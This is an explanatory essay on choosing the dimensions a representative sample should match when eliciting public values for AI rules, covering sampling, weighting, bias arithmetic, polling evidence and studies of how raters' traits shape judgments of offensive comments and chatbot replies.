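# Which population dimensions should a representative sample match when people's values are elicited for AI?

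## What does it mean for a sample to represent people's values?

A representative sample is a small group of people who stand in for a population too large to question. Pollsters use such samples to forecast elections, and governments use them to measure illness and unemployment. Developers of AI systems have recently begun to use them to learn how the public wants those systems to behave. The developer combines participants' answers into an *elicited norm*, which is a rule, rating or preference about AI behaviour. People differ in too many ways for a sample to match the population on all of them, so someone has to choose a few traits, or *dimensions*, to match. A different choice may yield a different norm.

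Suppose a company wants the public to write some of its chatbot's rules, such as whether the chatbot should give an opinion on abortion when a user asks, or how frankly it should talk about drugs with a sixteen-year-old. The company can afford to recruit 1,000 people, and it has to decide in which ways they should resemble the rest of the public. In a similar project, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

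The company first defines the population. This might be the adults of one country, the chatbot's users, or everyone its answers could affect, and each definition would call for a different sample of 1,000 people. Practical conditions can narrow the definition unintentionally. For example, OpenAI took only people who could read English, and lists this among the sources of bias in its sample. The company then chooses the dimensions the sample should match, and recruits by finding willing people and selecting among them. Next, it elicits their values, for example by asking them to rate replies, or to write rules and vote on one another's. Finally, it uses an *aggregation rule*, such as an average, a majority or a consensus threshold, to turn the 1,000 sets of answers into one norm.

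The choice of dimensions is one step on that list, but it affects several others. It determines who is recruited and whose answers are given more weight afterwards. It can also affect aggregation, if the company accepts only rules that win a majority among both the young and the old. The choice depends on the available data, since matching a trait requires a population figure and an answer from each participant. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) matched 1,002 American adults on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because their survey firm's tools did not let them include it.

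### Ways of choosing the 1,000

In *random sampling*, chance alone decides who takes part. The company numbers every adult on a population register and has a computer draw 1,000 of the numbers. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, says that for the method to work perfectly, it needs a complete list of the population, a known chance of selection above zero for every person on it, an answer from everyone selected, and weights that correct for any differences in those chances. The company would then hardly need to choose dimensions at all. Because selection doesn't depend on traits, even traits that nobody thought of appear in roughly the right proportions. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, give the example of identity theft. If 17 percent of a population are victims of it, a lottery of 100 people will contain about 17 victims, even if the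 organisers never ask about it. Chance does leave some error. In a population that is half female, about 95 out of every 100 draws of 1,000 people will contain between 469 and 531 women.

In practice, the condition about answers fails. No company can compel anyone to take part, and people who accept an invitation tend to differ from those who decline, which is called *self-selection*. If people who care little about climate change are less likely to volunteer to discuss it, as Flanigan and colleagues suppose, a lottery among the volunteers will put too few of them on the panel. An invitation to write rules for a chatbot may well attract people who already like chatbots, or who fear them. Random selection from the volunteers cannot correct this, because the sample will be skewed in the same way as the pool. Organisers therefore match the sample to the population, which requires them to specify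 the dimensions to match.

In *stratification*, the company divides people into groups before the draw and takes a set share of the sample from each. If 40 percent of the country lives in the north, it draws 400 of its 1,000 people at random from northerners. *Quotas* set a minimum and a maximum number of places for people with a given trait. In the climate example, 18 percent of the public are "not very concerned", so a panel of 100 has to include between 16 and 20 such people, even if they make up only 5 percent of the volunteers. *Weighting* counts some answers more than others after they are collected. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) describes an American mental health survey in which men made up 47.5 percent of the sample and 49.1 percent of the population. To close that gap, each man's answer has to count about 1.03 times and each woman's about 0.97 times.

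Matching of this sort assumes that the people who answered are as good as a random draw from everyone in their group, as Kalton explains for quota samples. For example, it assumes that the young women who signed up think like the young women who did not. The results depend mostly on this assumption when a company buys its participants from an opt-in internet panel, a pool of people who have volunteered to answer surveys for pay. Panel firms select by quota and weight the results, but Kalton expects some bias of unknown size to remain.

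A company also can't use the theory of random sampling to decide which traits to correct for. Zhao compares the American survey with similar ones elsewhere. The American team weighted by sex, age, marital status, race, education, region and urban or rural residence. A German team weighted by sex, age, marital status and employment, and an Australian team didn't weight at all. The teams that weighted barely explained why they chose those traits.

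Governments that want people to discuss a question at length sometimes convene a *citizens' assembly*, whose members are chosen by lottery, usually under quotas, to deliberate and make recommendations. The OECD's *Bringing public judgement to democracy* (2021) describes a two-stage *civic lottery* in which the authority invites a very large number of people at random, then holds a second lottery among those who volunteer to select a group that broadly mirrors the public. For a German assembly on democracy, the organisers invited 4,362 people from 76 municipalities to fill 160 places. According to Bürgerrat Demokratie's *How sortition works*, they matched the members on gender, age, education, federal state, size of municipality and migrant background, none of which is an opinion. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a practical guide for organisers, lists much the same criteria as usual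 and mentions attitudes as an occasional addition.

### Estimating, resembling, speaking for

People use the word "representative" for all of these methods and for much else. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller counted nine meanings in three 1979 papers, and *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis* (Ochsner, 2021) sets out the main ones. The word can be praise for a sample, given without evidence. It can also mean that nothing skewed the selection, that the sample is a miniature of the population, that it consists of typical cases, or that it includes at least one member of every group. Finally, it can be a loose label that the writer makes exact later, which is the only use Kruskal and Mosteller were willing to keep, and only for random samples. They found more confusion about the word in statistical writing than in newspapers.

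For a company that wants to know people's values, three meanings matter most, and they can come apart.

A sample may be representative because its answers *estimate* the population's. If 62 percent of the 1,000 want the chatbot not to share its views on abortion, then about 62 percent of the public would say the same. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the modern form of this idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. For Neyman, a representative method gives good estimates on average and shows how precise they are, whatever the particular sample looks like. Suppose the country has four regions, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of its people. The company could draw 250 participants from each to learn more about the small regions, then weight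 the answers by region, counting each answer from the largest region 1.6 times and each answer from the smallest 0.4 times. The estimate would still be sound, even though the regional mix of participants would not match the country's.

A sample may also be representative because it *resembles* the population. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who argued for sampling before sceptical colleagues in 1895, hoped for an "approximate miniature" of the country. Taken literally, this is impossible. Ochsner repeats a calculation with eight ordinary traits, including sex, marital status, region, occupation and income, each with two to six categories. They combine into 57,600 types of person, so a sample of 1,000 would include no one from at least 56,600 of them. A sample can therefore resemble the population only in certain respects, and the resemblance improves accuracy only if those respects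 are related to the question.

People did not always think a sample had to resemble the population to be accurate. In 1862 an American farming magazine asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. According to Chasalow and Levy, the department valued these reporters because they were *unlike* other farmers and could judge a harvest better than their neighbours. When the figures proved unreliable in the 1920s, the department began asking farmers only about their own farms, and from then on it mattered whether the farmers who answered were like those who did not. The same is true for the chatbot company, because it asks participants about their own values, and even a participant with good judgement cannot answer for people missing from the sample.

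In the remaining, political meaning, a group represents people if it *speaks for* them in a way that they can accept. Flanigan and colleagues call this legitimacy, and it depends on how the group's members were chosen as well as on who they are. Between 2017 and 2018, a rogue employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections instead of following the procedure. Activists who opposed the recommendations then asked whether the assembly had leaned towards a certain outcome, and it hardly mattered whether the seven resembled the Irish public. A familiar political rule can also override resemblance. The German assembly divided its places among the federal states according to their votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the states' governments sit. Bremen got 7 places and North Rhine-Westphalia got 14, despite having more than twenty times as many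 inhabitants.

The choice of dimensions depends on which meaning the company has in mind. Someone who wants accurate estimates should look for traits that correlate with the answers, as Chasalow and Levy point out, while someone with political aims will look for traits that matter socially, and these may differ. The word "representative" makes the two meanings easy to confuse, but a survey can estimate what people think quite well without giving them any say. In the 1930s and 1940s, the pollster George Gallup presented his surveys as a way to restore the "voice of the common man", when polling had close links to market research and served businesses, the press and political parties.

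### What the sample might match

The chatbot company could match its sample on five kinds of traits. *Demographic traits* are social categories such as age, sex, ethnicity, education, income and place of residence. They are the easiest to start with because census offices publish figures for many of them. *Attitudes* are people's views on politics in general or on the matter at hand, such as how much they worry about AI. Party preference belongs here because it is a view that a person can reconsider, though some researchers class it as demographic. *Moral foundations* are the basic moral concerns, such as care and purity, that psychologists who use Moral Foundations Theory distinguish and measure by questionnaire. Two people who vote alike may still disagree about whether a chatbot should write obscene jokes if purity matters a great deal to only one of them.

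*Lived experience* means having been through the situation that the norm governs. *Affected status* means being in a position to bear the norm's consequences. One definition of an affected population that Chasalow and Levy quote conflates the two: "populations who have direct experience with the public system in question". But a person can have either one without the other. Suppose a rule limits how far a judge may rely on a computer's risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. A woman who once waited in a cell for her bail hearing, and has since emigrated for good, has lived experience but no affected status, because the rule will never have consequences for her. A young man who has never been in a courtroom, but lives where the police make many arrests, has affected status without lived experience. So does a shopkeeper whom a released defendant might rob.

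Whichever kind of trait the company matches on, it will often hope to match other traits too. If it matches on age in the hope that the sample's views about technology will also match the population's, it is using age as a *proxy* for those views. This sometimes works, but a sample can match the population exactly on one dimension and differ greatly on another. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) accordingly defines representativeness with respect to a specific variable. For instance, the response is representative of age if people in every age group are on average equally likely to respond.

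A hypothetical example shows how little that can guarantee. Half the public is under 45, and one person in five in each age group worries a lot about AI. These worried people accept the company's invitation 10 percent of the time, and everyone else accepts 5 percent of the time. Both age groups therefore respond at a rate of 6 percent, so the sample matches the public on age, but a third of its members worry a lot about AI instead of a fifth. Quotas or weights for age would not correct this, because the age groups are already in the right proportions.

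The surplus of worriers may distort some of the chatbot's rules but not others. Ochsner argues that bias is a property of an estimate, not of a data set, so the same sample can mislead on one question and work well for another. People who fear AI may well want a chatbot to refuse more requests for help with chemistry, but there is much less reason to expect them to differ from other people on whether it should give distances in miles.

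## When does leaving out a dimension change the answer?

When a sample has too many people of one kind, how much they distort the resulting norm depends on how large the surplus is and how differently they answer. Suppose half the public likes chatbots (fans) and half doesn't (sceptics), and a company adopts any rule that at least 60 percent of its sample supports. If 70 percent of fans and 45 percent of sceptics want the company's chatbot to talk frankly about drugs with a sixteen-year-old, true support is 57.5 percent, and the company ought to reject the rule. But its invitation appeals more to fans, who make up 70 percent of the sample. Support in the sample is therefore 62.5 percent, and the company adopts the rule.

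The error follows from a little algebra. Let *p* be the fans' share of the population and *s* their share of the sample, and let *a* and *b* be the average answers of fans and sceptics. The population's average is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and the sample's is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*. Subtracting the first from the second leaves:

error = (*s* − *p*) × (*a* − *b*)

In the example, this is 0.20 × 25, or 5 points. Like quotas, the formula assumes that participants answer like the rest of their group. The table gives the error, in percentage points, for some other combinations.

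| Gap between the group's share of the sample and of the population | Groups' answers differ by 5 points | Groups' answers differ by 25 points | Groups' answers differ by 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20 points | 1 | 5 | 10 |

A wrong mix of fans and sceptics can reverse the decision only if the two groups fall on opposite sides of the threshold and the error is at least as large as the gap between the true figure and the threshold. The sample's figure is an average of the two groups' figures, so it lies between 45 and 70 percent whatever the mix. If more than 60 percent of both groups had supported the rule, no mix could have made the company reject it. Here the gap is 2.5 points, so a sample with 60 percent fans would have been enough to reverse the decision.

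### The general form, and two conditions for harm

Most populations don't divide neatly into two groups. The general formula gives each person a probability of taking part, and compares it with that person's answer:

error = covariance of participation and answer ÷ average participation

The *covariance* is the average of the two quantities multiplied together, minus the product of their averages. It is positive when people who are likely to take part also tend to support the rule. Suppose 7 percent of fans and 3 percent of sceptics accept the invitation, so average participation is 5 percent. The covariance is then 0.0025, and dividing it by 0.05 gives the same 5 points as before. When the formula uses probabilities of taking part, it closely approximates the expected error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, instead uses whether each person actually took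 part, recorded as one or zero, which makes the formula exact for any data set, however it was collected.

This formula has no term for any particular dimension. Leaving one out biases the result only if the trait is related both to taking part and to the answer. If fans and sceptics agree about a rule, as they may about giving distances in miles, a surplus of fans doesn't change the result. If they disagree but volunteer at the same rate, the sample's mix of fans and sceptics will be wrong only by chance.

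Both conditions apply to the relationship that remains after the company has matched its sample to the public on other traits. Suppose it sets quotas for age. Half the public is under 45, and 80 percent of these younger people are fans, compared with 20 percent of older people. Age affects opinions about the rule only because younger people are more likely to be fans. If fans are overrepresented among the volunteers only because young people volunteer more, the age quotas remove the whole error, and the company can ignore attitudes to chatbots.

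Matching on age corrects much less of the error if fans volunteer at 7 percent and sceptics at 3 percent in both age groups. A sample with the right number of young people is then still 64 percent fans. Measured support is 60.9 percent, and the company still adopts the rule. Although age predicts the attitude well in this example, matching on it reduces the error only from 5 points to 3.4, or by about a third.

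### Bias and chance

A *bias* is an error that would recur every time the company repeated the survey. Chance error varies from one draw to the next, and the *standard error* measures its typical size. For a percentage in a random sample, the standard error is the square root of *P*(1 − *P*)/*n*, where *P* is the share of people who support the rule and *n* is the number of participants. With 57.5 percent support, that is about 1.6 points for a survey of 1,000 people and 7.8 points for a panel of 40. The 5-point bias is about three times as large as the typical chance error in the survey, but smaller than the typical chance error in the panel.

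An unbiased survey of 1,000 people would wrongly adopt the drugs rule about 6 times in 100, while a survey with too many fans would adopt it about 95 times. Opinion on the rule is so closely divided that even an unbiased panel of 40, voting as its members would have answered a survey, would adopt it about 44 times in 100. A panel of 40 with too many fans would adopt it about 69 times.

Matching can also reduce chance error, though usually not by much. If the company draws exactly half its participants at random from each group, chance can no longer change the mix, and only the variation within each group remains. This proportional stratification multiplies the squared standard error by one minus the share of the variance in answers that the groups explain. Fans and sceptics differ by 25 points, but this difference explains only about 6 percent of the variance because people within each group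 disagree so much. The panel's standard error therefore falls by about 3 percent, from 7.8 points to 7.6, the same reduction as adding three members would have achieved.

*No Stratification Without Representation* (Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia, 2019) proves that this gain has almost no downside for a group the organisers know nothing about, such as the holders of an opinion nobody has asked about yet. If seats were divisible, stratification could never raise the variance in that group's number of seats. The variance would at worst stay the same, when the group is equally common in every stratum, and at best fall to zero, when each stratum contains only members of the group or only non-members.

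Seats cannot be split, so proportional shares have to be rounded. In *Paper*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, Gölz gives the example of the Irish Citizens' Assembly, where women were due about 50.66 of the 99 seats, so a lottery would have to decide between 50 and 51. This rounding adds chance error. To limit it, Benadè and colleagues line up the population stratum by stratum and cut the line into as many equal blocks as there are seats. Each block gets one seat, and if a block straddles two strata, a lottery decides which of them fills the seat. If every stratum is due at least one seat, the variance is at most (*N* − 1)/(*N* − *k*) times that of a simple lottery, for a population of *N* and a panel of *k*. For the Irish assembly the factor is 1.00003. The condition also limits how finely organisers can divide the population, since a panel of 50 can have at most 50 strata.

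The three then simulated panels of 50 using answers from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. One of them designed the strata from demographic traits, party and a few known attitudes, without seeing the attitudes the others would use to test his design. Ignoring rounding, his strata for 2016 reduced the variance by 14.9 percent for opinions on whether the government should reduce income inequality, and by 3.7 percent for opinions on whether the country spends too little on parks. The standard errors were therefore about 8 and 2 percent smaller. He also revised his strata twice after learning the topic of the question. One revision reduced the variance about as much as adding one seat would, and the other slightly increased it, so it isn't clear that organisers can pick better dimensions just by knowing what a panel will discuss.

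These results assume that everyone the lottery picks agrees to serve. Gölz acknowledges on Equality by Lot that self-selection invalidates the guarantees. Some assemblies have tried to solve this problem with quotas based on how concerned people are about climate change.

### More people do not remove a bias

A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. To show how misleading a large, biased sample can be, Meng rewrites the covariance formula as a product of three terms. The first is the correlation between taking part and the answer. The second is the square root of (*N* − *n*)/*n*, which depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample. The third is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much people disagree.

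Meng applied this to the 2016 American presidential election. The polls of the last weeks may together have reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. By comparing the unweighted answers to a large online survey with the actual results in each state, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and voting for Donald Trump. In an evenly divided electorate, this correlation would arise if 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters and 1.05 percent of everyone else answered the polls. Trump would then have 47.5 percent in the polls instead of 50, and the 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 points, but the realistic figure is about 5. By the same reasoning, the answers from the company's 1,000 participants, who include too many fans, are about as accurate as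 a random sample of 90 people.

In the same survey, Meng found no consistent bias in the share who supported Hillary Clinton. No one can estimate the correlation from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. Meng could calculate it only because the election had shown the actual vote shares. The public never votes on a chatbot's rules, so the company has to rely on outside evidence about which traits are related to both participation and answers.

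Weighting for a trait that is unrelated to the answer makes the estimate less precise. To correct the surplus of fans, the company would count each fan's answer 0.71 times and each sceptic's 1.67 times. This would remove the 5-point bias and leave a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 1.6 for a random sample of the same size, so the weighting is well worth doing. If fans and sceptics had agreed about the rule, the weights would have raised the standard error by about as much and removed no bias. When a trait is very strongly related to the answer, weighting can reduce both bias and variance, according to the survey blog The Data Diary (2025).

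### Which dimensions helped in practice

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested these ideas for the Pew Research Center using more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in internet panels, collected in the summer of 2016. They compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality US federal surveys, such as the shares of adults who vote, smoke or own their homes. They weighted the answers first by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region, and then by these traits plus party, ideology, voter registration and whether people identified as evangelical Christians.

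Without weights, the estimates were wrong by 8.4 points on average. Demographic weights reduced this error to 7.6, and adding the political traits reduced it by another 1.4. The panel firms had already filled demographic quotas, which probably left the demographic weights less to correct. More complex statistical methods never improved on the simplest by more than 0.3 points, so the choice of dimensions mattered more than the choice of method. With the simplest method, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews reduced the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the average bias at 6.3.

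The averages hide large differences between topics. On political engagement, the raw estimates were off by 22.3 points, mainly because far too many participants were voters. Demographic weights reduced that error by 2.9 points, while the full set of weights reduced it by 11.7. On family circumstances, neither set made much difference.

Weighting made the estimates about personal finances worse. The participants were poorer than the public but also better educated. Demographic weights reduced the influence of educated people, who tend to have more money, so the weighted sample was even poorer. Adding political traits to the weights increased the error again, because the panels also had too many registered voters, who tend to be better off. In the raw data, the excess of educated people and registered voters had partly offset the bias toward poorer people, and weighting removed that offset.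 Mercer and colleagues suggest adding a direct measure of people's economic situation. In a talk the year before, Mercer (2017) presented a comparison in which 12 of 17 online samples had larger errors after weighting than before.

Even weighting on the full set of traits did not help much when the people who joined a panel differed from others in their own group. Estimates for Hispanic adults were still wrong by about 10 points on average after weighting.

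Most of the benchmarks are facts about people's lives, not their values, so a chatbot company has reason to read them with some caution. The survey also asked for opinions, for which no true figure exists. Adding the political traits lowered support for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, from a 51 percent majority to 46 percent. Support for legal marijuana fell from 61 percent to 58. But the share who thought the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests stayed at 72 percent, and the share who thought immigrants strengthen the country fell by only one point. The political dimension thus mattered most for questions the parties were fighting over. The new figures for the health law and Obama's approval also seemed closer to those from polls based on random samples, although those polls have errors of their own.

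### Matching on past votes

Election pollsters have since made political weighting routine. About a quarter of national American polls weighted by party or past vote in 2016, and about three quarters did in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (2024). To weight by past vote, a pollster asks people how they voted in the last election, then adjusts the sample to match the official result. *How weighting by past vote can improve estimates of voting intentions* reports that the practice is common in many other countries and that earlier research on it found mixed results.

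Most people vote the same way from one election to the next, so matching a sample on past vote should make a poll more accurate. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) concludes that doing this perfectly could considerably reduce a poll's error, but in practice the benefit varied from survey to survey. It depended on how pollsters measured past votes and how well they allowed for changes in who would turn out. Across 611 polls from the last two weeks of the campaign, the average error in the margin between the two parties was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020, but most choices of method had little relationship with accuracy. Polls still overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.7 points, partly because Republicans in Republican areas answered less readily than their Democratic neighbours. A pollster who matched the sample on place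 alone would have missed this difference.

Matching a strong dimension may also add little if the sample already matches a related one. Pew Research Center has weighted its main panel by party since 2014, and added past vote in June 2025. Its *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* compares results with and without past vote. Of 184 estimates, 182 moved by one point or less. Pew warns that the effects may be larger in surveys that don't already weight by party.

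Weighting by past vote can also introduce error, because people forget or misreport how they voted. Suppose a sample is evenly split between two parties that each won half the vote. If one in ten of the loser's voters claims to have backed the winner, 55 percent of the sample will appear to support the winner. The pollster reduces their weight, and the loser's real supporters end up with 54.5 percent of the total weight instead of 50. On a question where the two sides differ by 25 points, this adds an error of 1.1 points to a sample that had none. Nishimura (2025), in *How Much Measurement Error in Recalled Vote Can Offset Nonresponse Error Reductions*, simulates the trade-off between this error and the nonresponse error that weighting removes. Pew reduces the problem by asking most of its panel members how they voted straight after the election and checking official records of who voted.

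Weighting by past vote sometimes improves one estimate and worsens another in the same poll. Abacus Data's *Research Methodology Analysis*, an undated page about a Canadian pollster's work, gives its final figures for the 2025 federal election with and without this weighting. The weighting raised the Conservatives from 35 percent to 39, closer to their result of 41.2. It lowered the Liberals from 45 percent to 41, but they won 43.7, so the error on their share grew from 1.3 points to 2.7. The page nevertheless lists both changes as improvements.

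A sample can also give an accurate total when its figures for the groups within it are wrong. Split Ticket's *2024 Showed The Value Of Polling* (2024), a commentary by election analysts, argues that polls weighted by recalled vote often came close to the result but did not show which groups had changed sides. AAPOR found that pollsters who agreed on the national result often disagreed widely about how particular groups would vote, especially Hispanic Americans. A company that accepts only rules with majority support among both the young and the old needs accurate figures for each group, and matching the whole sample on party or past vote does not guarantee them.

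## How much do demographic traits explain of people's judgments about AI and its outputs?

Organisers usually match a sample on demographic traits first, but having too many men or young people changes the elicited norm only if those groups answer differently from everyone else. Researchers can measure these differences by asking many people to rate the same texts and checking how much of the disagreement the raters' traits explain.

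Raters' judgments of one chatbot conversation differed widely by race. A user told the chatbot "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 judged the reply unsafe, 35 judged it safe and the rest were unsure (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*). Among the 23 Black raters, 70 percent judged it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. If that 34-point gap held for the whole population, a sample with 10 percentage points too many White people and 10 too few Black people would understate the share who judge the reply unsafe by 3.4 points.

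With so few raters, however, the gap has a standard error of about 13 points, and Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration. To learn whether traits matter in general, researchers need many texts and a way to separate a trait's effect from the individual habits of the raters who have it.

### Fifty answers from one person

Suppose ten women and ten men each rate 50 comments for offensiveness, and one of the women finds nearly everything offensive. Her high ratings raise the women's average, and an ordinary regression treats each one as independent evidence that women are stricter than men, even though they all come from one woman.

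A *random intercept* for each rater solves this problem. It is a term in the model for how strict that person is overall, so the model can attribute the 50 high ratings to her and not to her sex. A random intercept for each item does the same for comments that almost everyone finds offensive. With both, the number of people limits how precisely the model can estimate a trait's effect, however many ratings each person gives.

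In the POPQUORN dataset, 262 people gave about 13,000 ratings of the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments. Its creators, Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens, reported that ratings varied with several demographic traits, but their model had random intercepts only for comments, not for raters. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) repeated that analysis and found that the effects were no longer statistically significant once intercepts for raters were added.

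Adding rater intercepts barely changed the estimates but made the standard errors about three and a half times as large. In both versions, people aged 25 to 29 rated comments about 0.30 points lower on the five-point scale than the comparison age group. The 95 percent range for that difference runs from 0.21 to 0.39 points without rater intercepts, and from just below zero to 0.61 with them. The original analysis greatly overstated the certainty of an age difference, but the corrected one does not rule one out. The corrected analysis is more informative about gender, for which the estimate is close to zero and the range excludes any gap larger than about 0.16 points.

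### Four datasets of harmful language

Maurer and colleagues then ran a larger analysis of POPQUORN and three other English datasets of online comments that people had rated as hateful, toxic or offensive. They tested up to 19 traits of the raters, including attitudes where the datasets recorded them, and started from more than 300 features of the texts, such as the number of slurs, names or long words. They also tested *interactions*, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, age interacts with slurs if older and younger people disagree only about comments that contain slurs.

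With so many candidates, some would appear to matter by chance. The three therefore used Bayesian regression with random intercepts for raters and items and a prior that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90 percent credible interval excluded zero.

In POPQUORN and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 1,385 raters after filtering, no rater trait remained as an effect on its own. Most of the effects that remained, five of seven and eleven of fifteen respectively, concerned only the text. The rest were interactions involving rater traits. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the hate speech corpus, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while the pattern was reversed among liberals. Comparing old and young raters without considering politics would average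 these opposite differences and could easily find no age difference.

Interactions of this kind matter to a chatbot company even without an overall effect, because each of its rules concerns a particular kind of output. The age mix of the sample may matter for a rule about slurs, even though age makes little difference across comments in general.

Interactions between raters' traits and the content of texts can also be accidents of which texts the raters received. The model for the hate speech corpus linked Hindu raters to low ratings of texts full of slang, misspellings and foreign characters, but Hindu raters had happened to receive more of these texts.

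To see how well such patterns repeat, Maurer and colleagues split the raters of the third dataset, D3CODE, into two random halves with a similar mix of traits and analysed each separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. Care, a moral foundation, was the one rater characteristic that survived on its own in both halves. It is the importance a person attaches to protecting vulnerable people from harm. Many of the other effects were interactions between traits and wording. For example, women may have given higher ratings than men to texts with slurs related to prostitution.

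The fourth dataset contains toxicity ratings of comments, and the analysis covered three random subsets with different raters and comments. Whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought the site should remove it helped explain the ratings in all three. Maurer and colleagues take this as a sign that attitudes specific to an item explain more than broad social categories do. That is probably true, but wanting a comment removed is close to calling it toxic. A company also couldn't match its sample to the population on these answers, because nobody knows how the whole population would answer about each comment.

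This method is cautious, as the three acknowledge, and will miss some real effects, especially in a dataset with only 262 raters. The raters also judged comments written by people, and they may disagree in different ways about how offensive a chatbot's replies are.

### Group differences over chatbot replies

The lynching conversation is one of 1,340 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Homan and colleagues collected judgments from 252 raters in the United States and India over three rounds. In the last round, 104 Americans each rated 350 conversations, and other researchers use the data from that round under the name DICES-350. The statistical model included random intercepts for raters and conversations.

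Race alone made no clear difference to the ratings, except among seven people whom the researchers had grouped as "other". Gender probably made some difference, but the estimated chance that it was large was only 38 percent. The clearer results were *intersectional*: a combination of traits was associated with answers that neither trait would predict by itself. South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either sex to call a conversation safe. East Asian women's odds of choosing a less safe rating were about half those of White men.

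Age had a strong effect of its own. The odds of a "safe" rating changed by about 35 percent from each generation to the next, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to its text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, while according to a figure caption, "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

These results need confirmation in larger samples. Only 24 raters were East Asian, women and men combined, and only ten were Indigenous, another group for which Homan and colleagues report distinctive patterns. Allowing race to interact with the other variables raised the share of variation that the model attributed to these variables from 28.1 to 29.7 percent. Most of that share can't simply be attributed to demographics, because the variables included the round of data collection, which was associated with the largest differences.

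A larger study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found some differences between groups defined by a single trait. In it, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot replies to prompts about gender. They rated each reply for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. The statistical model again included random intercepts for participants.

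The abstract says that men rated replies "18% less toxic" than women did. This figure compares odds, on a scale that the researchers had reduced to "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". If half of women agree that a reply is toxic, it means that roughly 45 percent of otherwise similar men do. The other headline figures shrink in the same way:

| Difference reported | Comparison group, if half agree | Other group |
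|---|---|---|
| Men rate replies 18% less toxic than women | 50% of women | about 45% of men |
| Conservatives rate replies 27% more emotionally aware than liberals | 50% of liberals | about 56% of conservatives |
| Black raters rate replies 44% more emotionally aware than White raters | 50% of White raters | about 59% of Black raters |
| Black raters rate replies 58% more sensitive than White raters | 50% of White raters | about 61% of Black raters |
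| People aged 51 to 60 rate replies 41% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 | 50% of people aged 18 to 30 | about 37% of people aged 51 to 60 |

Ali and colleagues tested 70 differences and found 7 that were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce three or four. Three of the seven remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests: men saw less stereotypical bias than women, Black raters saw more sensitivity than White raters, and people in their fifties found the replies less helpful than young people did. The last result is hard to attribute to age, because people over 60 did not differ clearly from the young.

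Raters within the same group also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 among liberals, conservatives, White raters and Black raters.

Ali and colleagues then trained language models on ratings from one group at a time. Toxicity was about 3.5 percentage points lower in models trained on women's ratings than in models trained on men's. The way disagreement between raters was handled had a larger effect. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 percentage points more than training on the majority rating.

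### Can traits predict what a person will say?

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether giving a model separate layers for different demographic groups would help it predict individual people's ratings of toxic comments. The layers did not significantly improve its predictions. If traits strongly influenced judgments, knowing someone's age, sex, race and education should help a model predict that person's ratings.

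A later experiment, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), used combinations of traits and a wider range of judgments. It pooled about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 Americans, covering the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the politeness of emails, the offensiveness of the POPQUORN comments and the safety of the DICES-350 conversations. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and four traits of the rater, or from the text and a number identifying the rater.

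Demographic traits improved the model's predictions when it had already seen other ratings by the same people. Each person's identifying number improved them much more, and adding the traits to the number didn't help further. For people whose ratings the model had never seen, the traits made almost no difference in any of the five tasks.

The improvement for familiar raters came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If a dataset contains just one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, a model can use those traits to identify her and learn that she is a strict rater, without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. For people who shared their profile with many others, the gains were small and inconsistent.

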